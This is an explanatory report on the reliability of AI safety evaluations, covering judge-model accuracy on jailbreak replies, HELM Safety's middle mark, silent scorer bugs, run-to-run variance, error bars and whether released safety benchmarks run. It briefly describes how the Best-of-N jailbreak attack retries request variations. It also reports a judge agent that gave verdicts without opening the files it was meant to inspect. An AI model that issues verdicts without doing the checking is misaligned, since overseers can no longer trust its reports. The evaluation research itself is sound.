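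The worst results for automated scoring come from jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering harmful requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to test four trained classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, their accuracy was only slightly better than chance. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. This difference undermines the assumption that a judge has the same error rate on every model.

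The result looks worse than it would in everyday use because the researchers labelled only replies that StrongREJECT's classifier had already flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies harmful. The accuracy figures therefore describe difficult cases, though these cases determine whether an attack seems to work.

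False alarms are especially damaging when an attack makes many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, can try up to 10,000 variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any reply as harmful. Even if every reply were harmless, a judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at least one of 100 independent attempts about 63% of the time. In one of the paper's comparisons, correcting for false alarms moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least successful.

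Newer general-purpose judges do better on borderline replies but still miss some harm. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests judges for use in training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly flagged 25.8% of the harmless borderline replies, compared with 58.1% for the older GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.6 Sol also caught eight of the nine harmful borderline replies. The judge that the paper was testing had confidently passed ten other harmful replies. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only the same one of those ten. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a second, stronger judge will not necessarily expose the first judge's mistakes.

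### The middle mark in HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a set of safety benchmarks within the HELM library, scores a harmful answer 0, a safe one 1, and anything in between 0.5, then averages the scores. Shaik and colleagues tested this method on 26 open models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, which are small enough for devices with limited computing power. They ran four of HELM Safety's benchmarks: HarmBench, BBQ, the 100 short requests of Simple Safety Tests, and AirBench, whose 5,694 prompts come from regulations and company policies. They also ran the 21,318 prompts of SALAD-Bench, which has its own trained classifier, and converted the classifier's probabilities to the same three scores. In total, they collected 715,312 answers scored by judges or classifiers and 26,000 BBQ answers.

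The middle mark was often the most common. On HarmBench, GPT-4o gave it to 55% of the answers from the 16 models that a second judge also marked, but on Simple Safety Tests it gave it to only 6%. In HarmBench the mark covers replies that neither comply nor refuse, including gibberish, while in Simple Safety Tests it covers replies that might be unsafe.

On AirBench, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model not trained to follow instructions, has a higher average score than Meta's much newer Llama 3.2 3B. The last three rows below are calculated from the published shares.

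| AirBench result | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 7% | 43% |
| In between | 69% | 7% |
| Safe | 24% | 50% |
| Average, middle mark worth 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Average, middle mark worth 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Average, middle mark worth 1 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Average, middle answers left out | 0.77 | 0.54 |

GPT-2 Small ranks higher only if the middle mark is worth more than about 0.42. Shaik and colleagues conclude that the average partly measures whether a model can write a coherent reply. As evidence, they predicted which answers would get the middle mark from features such as fluency and prompt difficulty, even for models not used to build the predictor. Balanced accuracy was 80% on AirBench and 83% on HarmBench, compared with 50% for guessing.

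They recommend reporting the share of middle marks and propose multiplying the average score by the share of clear verdicts. This lowers GPT-2 Small's score to 0.18, but it penalises a model for answers that may be useless and harmless. Reporting the three shares separately seems better, because readers who worry about harmful text can compare the harmful shares (7% and 43%), and readers who need a model that reliably refuses can compare the refusal shares (24% and 50%). The problem is smaller for larger models, which received far fewer middle marks on AirBench.

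The study also compared two different judge models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on the same 6,400 HarmBench answers. They agreed on 75% of them. By the published counts, GPT-4o marked 6.8% as harmful and Llama marked 15.6%. On Simple Safety Tests, which Shaik and colleagues consider more stable, the judges agreed on 81%. Yet the share of answers that one judge marked harmful and the other safe rose from 4% on HarmBench to 11% on Simple Safety Tests. Among answers to which both judges gave a clear verdict, they contradicted each other on about 11% in HarmBench and 12% in Simple Safety Tests. Its simpler requests led to fewer marks between safe and harmful but did not make the judges agree more about harm. The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was more accurate.

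### Two silent faults in the LM Evaluation Harness

Scoring with fixed rules avoids disagreements between judges, but the code that applies the rules can contain errors. One BBQ question asks whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, when the passage says only that they were trying to book a cab. *BBQ*, UK Government BEIS's documentation for the Inspect Evals version, gives the correct answer as "Can't be determined". Other questions word this answer differently, so the code has to identify which answers mean "unknown".

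The harness's faulty BBQ code, which misclassified more than 8,000 answers, identified "unknown" answers by position. According to Zhao and colleagues, it used the fixed Python range [2:13], which covers positions 2 to 12, counting from zero. When a different dataset had other answers in some of those positions, Python reported no error because every position still contained an answer.

The second fault affected ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches a reference summary. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If the reference is "the council approved the new bridge" and the model writes "the council rejected the new bridge", five of the six words match and the score is about 0.83. The harness reported scores near 1 for Llama 3.1 8B on all the summarisation tasks in LongBench, a test of long documents,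 which would mean the model had reproduced the references almost word for word. Zhao and colleagues attribute the scores to a bug in the metric's computation.

Neither fault stopped the run or produced a number outside the permitted range. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a case of the test oracle problem, in which nobody has an independent source for the right output, so the software's own output becomes the standard. Another of their examples is the `mean_iou` metric in Hugging Face's Evaluate library, which was supposed to compare the area a model marks in an image with the correct area. The code divided the overlap by the correct area alone instead of by the total area covered by either, so a model could mark far too much without losing points. Such faults are a minority of the problems users report, but users can report only the faults they notice.

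Judge models can fail silently too. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents that use risky third-party add-ons, the judge is an agent that is supposed to inspect files from each run. When the researchers tried Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it used no tools in 64.5% of the completed calls. It often based its verdict on the marking instructions and a description of the task, without opening the files. The problem was visible in the log of the judge's tool calls and could not have been found from the verdicts alone.

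### Tests that would catch them

A unit test gives the scorer an input whose correct mark is known. For the invented bank request, the test's author could write four replies: a plain refusal, a refusal followed by a usable scam message, a scam message alone, and gibberish. The test checks all four marks whenever someone changes the code or the judge. For ROUGE-L, identical texts should score 1, and texts with no words in common should score 0. The second check would catch a metric that gives everything a score near 1, but it would miss a fault elsewhere in the program, such as code that passes the reference to the metric in place of the model's summary. The test can find that fault only by running the whole task with a dummy model that returns prepared answers.

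People who write unit tests also tend to build their own assumptions into them. Someone who believes that the "unknown" answers are always in positions 2 to 12 will probably put them there in the test. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend metamorphic tests, which change the input in a way that has a known effect on the score, so the test's author doesn't need to know the right score beforehand. If a test rearranges BBQ's possible answers and updates the data to match, every mark should stay the same, and the harness's code would have failed this test. If a test pairs each LongBench summary with the reference for a different document, the average ROUGE-L score should fall sharply. If a test adds a wrongly marked area to an image, the `mean_iou` score should fall, but the faulty version's score would not have changed.

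The same method works for judge models. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated replies into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. For regulated advice, the judge Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but it gave nearly every reply the same verdict. After correction for chance, its agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A test set for a judge therefore needs a reasonable number of both safe and unsafe replies.

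Differential testing compares independent implementations. BBQ is a good candidate because the LM Evaluation Harness, Inspect Evals and HELM each have a version. A good test is to give two of the scorers the same saved answers and read every item on which they differ. The harness's fault misclassified more than 8,000 answers, so this test would have made it obvious. Zhao and colleagues suggest making this comparison a condition of releasing a new metric. Comparing the versions' published scores would not be enough, because the runs differ in other ways. For example, AIMS's *BBQ*, a Stanford lab's page of HELM Safety results, covers 999 items and notes that the run is not the original evaluation.

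The comparison is less useful if both programmers copied the same code or misread the same instructions. Agreement between judge models has a similar weakness. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the classifiers were nearly unanimous on some requests and still disagreed with the human labels. A judge therefore needs to be checked against human labels on replies from the models and attacks that the benchmark will use. The sample should include replies the judge passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones cannot reveal the harm it missed.

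## Why does one benchmark give different scores on different runs?

A team can pin every input it controls, check its scorer against human labels, and still get a different score the next day. Some of the difference is chance, because models generate text partly at random and the arithmetic on the server can vary slightly. The choice of requests also adds chance variation, since a benchmark's author may write 200 out of the thousands that would have served equally well. These effects raise some scores and lower others, so they shrink as a team adds items or runs. A different prompt, scaffold, provider or implementation can cause systematic variation, which shifts the score in the same direction every time. More runs measure the shifted score more precisely but do not remove the shift.

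### Asking the same question again

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Across all 20 replies, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label, depending on the model. The figures for a single temperature are more relevant to most benchmarks, which use only one. They were 13% to 24% at temperature 1 and 5% to 12% at temperature 0.

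A good part of this variation comes from the middle label, partial help. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label at least once in the 20 replies. This fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. The total score varies much less than the individual labels, because some requests change from refusal to compliance while others change the other way.

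Results are far less stable on some topics than on others. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were. Copyright was also the category in which Zhang's judge was most sensitive to the wording of its instructions. A benchmark with many copyright requests will therefore probably vary more between runs than one about weapons.

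The judge also adds some variation. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 of the requests, yet the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled the identical replies differently for nine of those requests. Before attributing a changed score to the tested model, a team can run the judge twice on the same saved replies and compare the scores.

### Why temperature 0 does not fix the answer

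At temperature 0, a model always picks the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same reply every time. In Larsen's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same reply all five times for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%.

The likely cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds another 0.4, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that fast inference software chooses the order of addition according to the size of the calculation, and that servers process several requests together in a batch.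 The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token scores alone and in a batch. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick the other one, and the rest of the reply can then differ.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B received one prompt, first alone and then in a batch of eight identical copies. The replies differed from the 58th token onwards. Batches of 32 and 128 made no difference. Because the example uses only one prompt, it shows only that batch size can change a reply. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that the number and type of graphics processors also changed replies when models ran in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. It recommends a 32-bit format for anyone who relies on a single run at temperature 0. A team that queries a company's hosted model usually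 controls neither the batch nor the number format.

Batching seems to have little effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared the replies of three small models under different batch conditions. Kadadekar read 63 cases in which the label seemed to have changed and found only 17 real changes in behaviour. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer no longer recognised. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, or less than one request in a benchmark of 200. Larsen's 5% to 12% is much higher partly because it counts any change across five replies, uses three labels and includes the judge's inconsistency.

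Kadadekar also reran 55 of the apparent changes on vLLM, the inference program involved in the TriviaQA discrepancy. The standard version reproduced 22 of them. None appeared with a setting that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. This setting is worth using when a team runs the model itself and needs results that do not depend on the batch.

Agents' scores vary more because agents take many steps, and a small early difference can lead them to open a different file or run a different command. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus used three models and two scaffolds to collect 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for an agent to repair. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature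 0. A published improvement of two or three points, based on one run of each system, could therefore be due to chance.

### Scaffolds, providers and computing resources

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compared how four evaluation codebases run GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. Each worded the prompt differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, this spread was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it repeated the same implementation.

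The scaffold had a larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Two teams that use the same 500 tasks with different scaffolds can therefore be testing quite different systems. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the best available product for finding out what a model can do. For tests of dangerous capabilities, the best available product is usually more relevant, since an attacker would choose the scaffold that works best.

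The choice of provider also affects an open model's score. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through various providers, averaging four runs for each, and found differences between providers for every model. The causes were mostly ordinary faults, such as providers rejecting requests because of rate limits, returning empty replies, or cutting replies off before the advertised maximum length. In one case, Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three levels. These faults affected newer models more than established ones.

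These score gaps between providers reflect both failed requests and worse answers. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer, which it does not normally do for its published results. On a benchmark of harmful requests, empty replies could make a model look safer, as garbled ones can.

The way a program calls the model can matter even when the model's developer is also the host. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard chat interface on tau-bench, which simulates customer service. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Epoch AI calls the scaffold the biggest influence in one passage and the provider the biggest in another. Which matters more probably depends on whether the benchmark uses an agent and how many companies host the model.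 *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service* (2026) concluded from measurements of hosted open models that a model's name is not enough to identify what a user gets.

Scores on agent benchmarks also depend on the computer the agent works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six levels of computing resources. The model scored six points higher with no resource limits than with the recommended limits strictly enforced. Extra resources up to about three times the recommended level mainly prevented crashes, and the change in score could have been due to chance. Beyond that level, the agent began to solve tasks by methods that needed more memory, such as installing large packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

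Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the models were tested with the same set-up. On a hacking benchmark, a tight memory limit could hide a model's dangerous ability, just as a missing tool in the sandbox can.

### Measurements on safety benchmarks

Most of the evidence from Epoch AI and Anthropic concerns capability. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured similar effects on safety tests, using six leading models and 60,112 scored answers. The tests were BBQ; TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions; a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's opinion; and a mixture of harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful. Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds.

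Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points each. One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, and the other had a second copy of the model criticise the first copy's answer. The third scaffold, called map-reduce, splits a task into parts, handles each part in a separate call and combines the results. It lowered the average from 75.9% to 68.6%.

Much of the map-reduce loss seems to have occurred because the calls that worked on the parts rarely received the multiple-choice options, although the final call did. Gringras put the options back for 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA and retested five models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss, but Llama 4 recovered none. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a scaffold has weakened a model's safety training, since the scaffold may have changed the question.

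The same scaffold can also have opposite effects on different models, which the averages don't show. Under map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the sycophancy test fell by 16.8 points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so a single correction factor for the scaffold would be wrong for both. Gringras calculates that the scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but someone choosing between two particular models still can't safely ignore the scaffold.

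In a separate experiment, five models answered 220 items both as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. Scores in the open-ended format were 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on the sycophancy test. GPT-5.2 had the best sycophancy score in the multiple-choice format, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best in the open-ended format. Code marked the multiple-choice answers and a judge model marked the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect changes in both question format and scorer. They are still a fair estimate of how much two teams' scores could differ if each team built a reasonable version of the same test.

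### Standard errors and paired comparisons

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard error used earlier for a refusal rate. For a share *p* of unsafe answers on *n* items, it is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose models A and B receive the same 200 harmful requests. A gives unsafe answers to 48 (24%) and B to 36 (18%), with standard errors of about 3.02 and 2.72 points. An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of requests. The standard error of the difference is then √(3.02² + 2.72²), or about 4.1 points, and the 95% interval for the six-point gap runs from about −2 to 14 points. The interval includes zero, so a team using this comparison could not rule out that the models are equally safe.

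The unpaired comparison allows for the possibility that B happened to get easier requests, but B got exactly the same ones. A paired comparison uses this fact by looking at the results request by request:

| | B unsafe | B safe |
|---|---|---|
| A unsafe | 32 | 16 |
| A safe | 4 | 148 |

The models differ on only 20 requests. The team scores each request +1 if only A was unsafe, −1 if only B was unsafe, and 0 if the results matched. The average is (16 − 4) / 200, which is again 0.06. The variance is 20/200 − 0.06², or 0.0964, so the standard error is √(0.0964 / 200), about 0.022. The interval now runs from about 1.7 to 10.3 points, which is good evidence that A is less safe on requests of this kind. As a rough check, if the models were equally safe, each of the 20 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a split of 16 to 4 or wider would occur only about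 1.2% of the time.

The paired calculation requires either the item-by-item results or the correlation between the two models' scores, which is about 0.71 here. Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the paired difference and its standard error. Readers who have only the two overall percentages can calculate only the wider interval.

All of these formulas assume that the items are independent. A safety benchmark might put each of 50 harmful requests into four jailbreak templates and count the resulting prompts as 200 items. If a model always treated the four versions of a request alike, the benchmark would contain only 50 independent results, and the true standard error would be twice the calculated one. To correct for this, Miller proposes a clustered standard error, which accounts for how closely results within a group agree. On DROP, a reading test with many questions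 about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

Small benchmarks can miss fairly large differences. In one of Miller's examples, under illustrative assumptions, a paired test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points. In another, a benchmark with 198 questions and one answer per question can reliably detect only differences of at least 13.2 points. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so it is unsurprising that Epoch AI could not distinguish a spread of 74% to 80% from chance.

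Few libraries help with these calculations. Zhao and colleagues found that 22.8% of libraries (13 of 57) can quantify uncertainty, and 8.8% can warn users automatically when a score has worsened since an earlier run. Inspect has a built-in function for the standard error, which Miller found to be correct, and it records in its logs the item scores needed for a paired comparison. If a library lacks these features but saves a result for every item, users can do the calculations in a spreadsheet.

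### How many times to run each item

Running each item several times reduces the part of the standard error that comes from randomness in the model's answers. It can't reduce the part that comes from the choice of items. If each item runs *K* times, the standard error of the average score is

√((variance between item means + average variance within items / *K*) / *n*)

The variance between item means is large when a model nearly always fails some items and nearly always passes others. If the model's answers to the same item differ from run to run, the variance within items is large. Miller's rule is to increase *K*, the number of repeats per item, until the average within-item variance divided by *K* is much smaller than the variance between item means, after which more repeats make little difference.

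Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, a within-item variance of 0.05 and a variance between item means of 0.15. The last row of the table shows the effect of doubling the number of items instead of repeating them.

| Items | Runs per item | Answers needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 0.030 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 200 | No limit | No limit | 0.027 |
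| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.022 |

Five runs bring the standard error close to its minimum of 0.027. But 400 different items, run once each, give a more precise score than 200 items run any number of times. A benchmark author with money for 1,000 answers should therefore add items before paying for repeats, if good items are available. People who use someone else's benchmark can't add items, so repeats are often their only option.

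Repeats are more useful for comparing two models. The same items tend to be hard for different models, and a paired comparison removes much of this shared variation, so the randomness of the answers makes up a larger part of the remaining uncertainty. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured this across many pairs of models and found that the randomness was typically the larger part. In an example with HumanEval's 164 problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points without pairing or repeats, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and enough repeats. Wang used only tests with right and wrong answers, so the balance may differ for refusals.

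A common shortcut is to run the whole benchmark five times and report the standard deviation of the five totals. Wang points out that this ignores the variation that comes from the choice of items, because all five runs use the same ones. In the example from the table, the standard deviation would be about 0.016, half the standard error of a single run. This figure is appropriate if only the exact items matter, for instance when a company has promised that its model will refuse a specific list of requests, but it is too small if the 200 requests are meant to represent harmful requests in general.

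Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce randomness, unless that is the temperature of interest. Suppose a model writes the scam message in 40% of its attempts at normal settings. At temperature 0, it may refuse every time because refusing is its most likely response. The result would be more repeatable, but it would miss the 40% of requests that produce the message in normal use. Lowering the temperature can also make the total a less precise estimate for all requests. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the variance between items, because items that the model passed some of the time become items that it always passes or always fails.

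Larsen's results still show the appeal of temperature 0. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1. A sensible compromise is to test at the temperature users will get and repeat the test several times. Epoch AI does roughly this in its benchmarking programme, using each provider's default temperature and running most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. It displays one standard error on either side of the average.

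### What error bars cannot reveal

An error bar can show that a difference between scores is probably too large to be due to chance. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a margin of three points. Epoch AI suspects that different evaluation settings caused the gap, but the error bar can't show which settings, or which score better reflects the model's ability.

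If the same fault affects every run, the error bar may not reveal it. Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15% over Epoch AI's 16 runs of GPQA Diamond. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model often failed to give its answer in the required format, and the scorer gave those replies no points. More runs would have narrowed the interval around 15%, which is a poor measure of the model's scientific knowledge. The problem was obvious only because the score could be compared with guessing, and most safety benchmarks have no such baseline.

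In Gringras's tests of agent frameworks, a mistake in the pattern that extracted answers from replies created a false gap of 48 points on a test of factual recall. A gap of that size would pass any test of statistical significance. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw replies next to their scores.

Close agreement between teams' scores doesn't rule out faulty tasks either, because every team runs the same ones. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken.

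Larger benchmarks make a shared error more misleading. Suppose a badly worded prompt raises a model's measured unsafe rate three points above its true rate of 24%. With 200 items, the 95% interval extends about six points either side of the score, so it will usually include the true rate. With 20,000 items, it extends about 0.6 points and will almost never include it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found this pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the amount of data grew, because they did not account for the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt.

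Messing proposes trying several judges and prompts, measuring how much the results differ, and including that variation in the error bar. The corrected intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. A safety team could do the same on a small scale by scoring its saved replies with three judges and two sets of instructions. The wider interval would still account only for the choices the team varied. If all six combinations used the same faulty code to extract the verdict, the interval would not reflect the resulting error.

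## Do released benchmarks and libraries work for other people?

Another team can rerun a benchmark, repeat its items or try a second judge only if the released code works on that team's computers. Chu, Shen and colleagues tested this for 31 safety benchmarks in *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026). They counted a benchmark as runnable if its example scripts ran, even if the testers had to fix something first. The test ended when the script finished, so it did not show whether the scores matched the published ones.

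### A test of 31 safety benchmarks

Chu and colleagues searched Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar for benchmarks released between 30 November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and 1 November 2024. They covered jailbreaks, hallucination (plausible but false statements), and prompt injection, in which an attacker adds text that diverts a model from its user's request. The search returned 39 papers. The team removed surveys, irrelevant papers and papers that only used someone else's benchmark, which left 31. For comparison, they took 382 other papers on the same topics from four reading lists on GitHub.

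Of the 31 benchmark papers, 27 (87%) had a public code repository, compared with 44% of the comparison papers. The team then checked the code with Pylint and Radon, two programs that examine Python code without running it. Pylint gives a mark out of ten for following conventions and avoiding likely errors. The benchmarks averaged 5.94 and the other papers 5.23. This difference is small, and when the team repeated the analysis 31 times, leaving out a different benchmark each time, it lost statistical significance in 8 of the repeats. Benchmark authors also updated their code more often, and that result held in every repeat. The team found no detectable difference between the two groups in code complexity or maintainability.

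This kind of analysis can't detect missing packages or wrong file paths. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, therefore independently tried to run each repository on a server with four A100 GPUs. They followed the readme, ran the example scripts with the recommended settings and requested access to models or data when needed. They could fix bugs, but they marked the code as not runnable if it still didn't run after four hours of setup and debugging. When the two disagreed, the team kept the more favourable result. The work took more than 220 hours.

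The published percentages for each topic correspond to these numbers of papers:

| Result | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks | Hallucination | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran unmodified | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Did not run | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Repository without code | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No repository | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 13 | 31 |

Chu and colleagues report that 68% of the benchmarks had runnable scripts and 39% ran unmodified. Both figures are shares of all 31 papers, including the seven without any code. Among the 24 with code, 21 (88%) eventually ran and 12 (50%) ran unmodified. The lower figures are useful to someone who has just read about a benchmark and wants to know whether they can use it, while the higher ones apply once they have found the code.

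Of the 27 repositories, nine needed repairs and three never ran, so 12 (44%) did not run unmodified. The paper says that 61% of benchmark repositories need modifications before they can run, but that figure is everything other than the 39% that ran unmodified, so it includes papers that have no repository.

These results are probably better than most users would get. The published agreement statistics imply that one tester got 21 repositories working and the other got only 19. Even the successful attempts took about two hours on average, from the start of debugging to the end of the example script. Of the 42 researchers with experience in the field whom the team surveyed, 32 typically spend less than two hours finding out whether a repository is usable when they don't have to use it. Some of them would presumably have given up on benchmarks that Chu and colleagues counted as runnable.

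The most common problems were mismatched package versions and scripts that pointed to folders that did not exist. All three outright failures came from setup or debugging, not from scripts that took too long. Whether a benchmark called a company's hosted model or ran downloaded weights made no clear difference, since using downloaded weights added only five to ten minutes. Static analysis found an average of 0.11 errors per repository, yet half of the repositories with code did not run as released. Most of the code was therefore valid Python that needed a different environment from the one a new user would have.

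An installation guide should describe that environment. Of the 24 repositories with code, 23 had a usable guide, but only five of the guides (16% of all papers) were flawless. Fourteen led to some problem during setup, and four worked but left out package versions, so they could stop working after a package upgrade. All 27 public repositories included the data their scripts needed, but only 61% of the papers had a data guide. Without one, users must infer the format and any preprocessing from the code, and a wrong guess may change the score without stopping the run.

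### Two repairs to the same fault

Much of the trouble with versions came from a single package. OpenAI's Python client library sends prompts to the company's models and returns their replies, and 21 of the 27 repositories used it. Version 1.0 replaced the command for requesting a reply:

```python
# before version 1.0
openai.ChatCompletion.create(model=name, messages=prompt)

# from version 1.0
client = openai.OpenAI()
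client.chat.completions.create(model=name, messages=prompt)
```

Six repositories had dependency problems as a result. Four used the old command without specifying a version of the library, so a new user would install the latest version and the script would stop with an error. One line in the dependency file, such as `openai==0.28`, would probably have fixed this. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library could run all their code.

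One tester got past these errors by following OpenAI's migration guide and rewriting the commands. The other either wrote a wrapper, a layer of code that translates between the old and new commands, or altered the library's internals while the program was running. Both approaches worked. But if two research groups made these repairs, each would report a score under the benchmark's name without having run exactly what its author released. Readers would not know this unless the groups published their changes.

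Chu and colleagues did not measure whether the repairs changed any scores. They cite a user's report that different versions of the library produced very different replies to the same prompt with the same seed. That is weak evidence, because hosted models can vary between runs anyway.

The way a repair handles errors could plausibly change the score. Suppose a model answers 20% of the invented benchmark's 200 harmful requests unsafely, but ten replies take too long to arrive. One group's repair sends those requests again, while the other's records empty replies, which the scorer counts as safe. If the ten requests are typical, the second group misses about two unsafe replies and reports 19%. However, detailed harmful instructions usually take longer to write than a refusal, so slow replies are more likely to be unsafe. If all ten were, the second group would report 15%.

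Pinning the library avoids this disagreement. It takes the least work for the benchmark's author, who already has a working set-up and can list its versions in minutes. If 30 groups each spend two hours on the same repair instead, they lose 60 hours in total. A pinned client can still stop working if the company's servers no longer accept its requests.

### Evidence since 2024

The test covers code that is now at least two years old, so it is better evidence about the early years of safety benchmarks than about current practice. Chu and colleagues found no significant trend in runnability or Pylint scores within the period they studied, but their half-year groups contained only 2, 9, 16 and 3 benchmarks, so they could easily have missed a real improvement. The only significant change was in the share of benchmarks with a usable installation guide, which rose from 50% in the first half of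 2023 to 100% in every later period. That change comes from a single repository without a usable guide, one of the two in the first group.

Many newer benchmarks are also harder to package because they test agents. An agent benchmark has to supply tools and an environment as well as prompts and a scorer, so more parts can break. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 such benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025. Scoring may be easier to rerun for 28 of the 40, which use fixed rules and don't need a judge model. The team ran four of the benchmarks to compare how they rank models, but did not test how many of the 40 work.

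*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, a 2026 pilot audit, suggests that the environments are a weak point. It scored how fully each paper explained how its evaluation was run. Agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark, though these averages are rough because the audit covered only twelve papers. No agent benchmark fully specified its harness, mainly because the papers relied on changeable repository tags instead of container digests, which is easy to correct.

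The closest later test of whether released code runs comes from a neighbouring field, security research that uses language models or agents. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) tried 18 code releases from this field. Eleven of the papers date from 2025 or 2026. Ten releases completed their workflow unmodified, and one more did after Chen installed missing packages. The main causes of failure were missing or incompatible dependency files, and some releases also needed outside services or datasets.

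In Chen's test, 56% of the releases ran unmodified, close to the 50% for Chu and colleagues' repositories with code. After repairs, Chen got only one of eight failed releases running, whereas Chu and colleagues' testers got nine of twelve running. Different rules probably explain much of this gap, since Chen repaired only the environment and Chu and colleagues' testers could also fix the benchmark's code. Chen worked alone and calls the results exploratory, and 18 releases are too few to show whether practice has improved.

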